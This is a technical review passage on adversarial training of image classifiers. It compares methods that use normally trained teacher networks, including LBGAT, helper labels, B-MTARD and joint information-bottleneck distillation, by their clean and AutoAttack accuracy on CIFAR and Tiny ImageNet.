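Normally trained networks are much more accurate on clean images than robust networks are, so several methods use one to guide robust training. But its predictions are nearly hard labels. If its logits for a cat picture are 15 for cat, 5 for dog and 0 for truck, the softmax gives cat 0.99995, and the difference between dog and truck almost vanishes.

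In *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020) instead train the robust network so that its logits for a perturbed image resemble the normal network's logits for the clean one. The target therefore keeps the five-point gap between dog and truck. They argue that the robust network inherits the normal network's more accurate class boundaries.

Wu and colleagues list this method at 62.99% clean and 31.20% AutoAttack accuracy for WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-100. Their own hard-label network scored lower on both measures, at 61.12% and 28.45%, but hard labels did about as well as the method when the weights were averaged and perturbed, reaching 63.11% and 30.73%. Wu and colleagues also question the method because a normal network's high confidence may be an unsuitable target for a robust network.

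Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) use the normal network to label extra images. They argue that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from the training images than necessary, which costs clean accuracy. As *HALO* (2025) explains, their method doubles the adversarial perturbation and labels the resulting "helper" image with the class that a normal network predicts for the image at the original perturbation:

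helper image = x + 2δ

helper label = the normal network's top class for x + δ

Suppose the normal network mistakes a perturbed cat for a dog. The robust network must classify that image as a cat, but it learns to classify the image with twice the perturbation as a dog, so the boundary has to lie between them. Vertex mixup also doubles the perturbation but gives the farther image a uniform label. The helper label, "dog" in this example, is hard, so the helper method changes the label's class rather than its certainty. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes the helper loss as an extra term added to TRADES.

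The loss in robustness depends heavily on the baseline. In this table, the helper figures for CIFAR-10 come from *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023), and those for Tiny ImageNet come from Wu and colleagues. The TRADES figures come from separate training runs.

| Network and dataset | Helper method | TRADES | Source of TRADES figures |
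|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.90 / 49.08 | 82.95 / 50.10 | Wu and colleagues |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 86.12 / 51.75 | 86.26 / 54.01 | Zhou and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 52.60 / 18.14 | 48.49 / 17.35 | Wu and colleagues |

On the small CIFAR-10 network, the helper method gains about two points of clean accuracy and loses one point of robustness. On Tiny ImageNet, it dominates TRADES. On the large CIFAR-10 network, a carefully tuned TRADES baseline dominates the helper method, so it is unclear whether helper labels improve the trade-off in general. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) proposes a way to create helper images with less computation and reports higher clean accuracy without a loss of robustness.

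### One teacher for each kind of image

Another approach is to let a normal teacher label the clean image and a robust teacher label the perturbed one. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) calls its version B-MTARD. The loss has one term for each teacher:

w₁ · CE(student on x, normal teacher on x) + w₂ · CE(student on x′, robust teacher on x′)

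Two rules keep either teacher from dominating. One slowly adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ so that the student learns from both teachers at a similar speed. The other adjusts each teacher's temperature in steps of 0.001, raising it when the teacher's prediction has lower entropy than the student's. The normal teacher's nearly hard labels therefore soften during training.

Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) compare B-MTARD with their own two-teacher method, joint distillation, in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*. Joint distillation builds on information bottleneck distillation (IBD), in which the student matches a robust teacher's soft labels and internal features. It adds a normal teacher's labels and features for clean images, but gives the clean terms a weight of only 0.1. Each table cell shows clean accuracy,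 then AutoAttack accuracy, for a ResNet-18 student.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, PGD | 83.40 / 47.76 | 56.21 / 25.48 |
| RSLAD, one robust teacher | 83.40 / 51.49 | 58.05 / 28.39 |
| IBD, one robust teacher | 83.62 / 51.78 | 58.28 / 29.04 |
| Joint distillation, two teachers | 84.02 / 51.89 | 59.45 / 28.79 |
| B-MTARD, two teachers | 89.52 / 45.12 | 65.25 / 23.06 |

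B-MTARD has by far the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robustness. Compared with RSLAD, it gains 6.12 points on clean CIFAR-10 images and loses 6.37 under AutoAttack. Even the hard-label network is 2.64 points more robust than B-MTARD under AutoAttack, but only 0.56 points more robust under PGD, so an evaluation with PGD alone would miss most of this gap. Showing that B-MTARD improves the trade-off would require tuning a one-teacher method to about 89.5% clean accuracy and comparing its robustness with B-MTARD's.

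Joint distillation trades much less of one accuracy for the other. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 1.17 points higher than IBD's and its robust accuracy is 0.25 points lower. On CIFAR-10, it is slightly better on both, but retuning IBD removes most of that advantage. With a little more weight on clean images, IBD reached 83.65% clean and 52.07% robust accuracy, for a harmonic mean of 64.19, compared with 64.16 for joint distillation. The harmonic mean printed for RSLAD, 62.91, is too low. RSLAD's two accuracies give 63.67, which reduces joint distillation's lead over it from 1.25 points to about 0.5.

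Another experiment suggests that the weights on the two teachers mainly determine how the student trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy. When Takahashi and colleagues added B-MTARD's balancing rules to joint distillation, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.02% to 86.77% and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 51.89% to 47.14%. Joint distillation also requires a second teacher and takes about 1.5 times as long to train as IBD, which takes 260 minutes.

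The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy also depends on the size of the student. Compared with IBD, the joint student with about a million weights gained 0.69 points on clean images and lost 0.74 under AutoAttack. With 21 million weights, it gained 1.15 points and lost only 0.16. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that a larger student learns better from two very different teachers.
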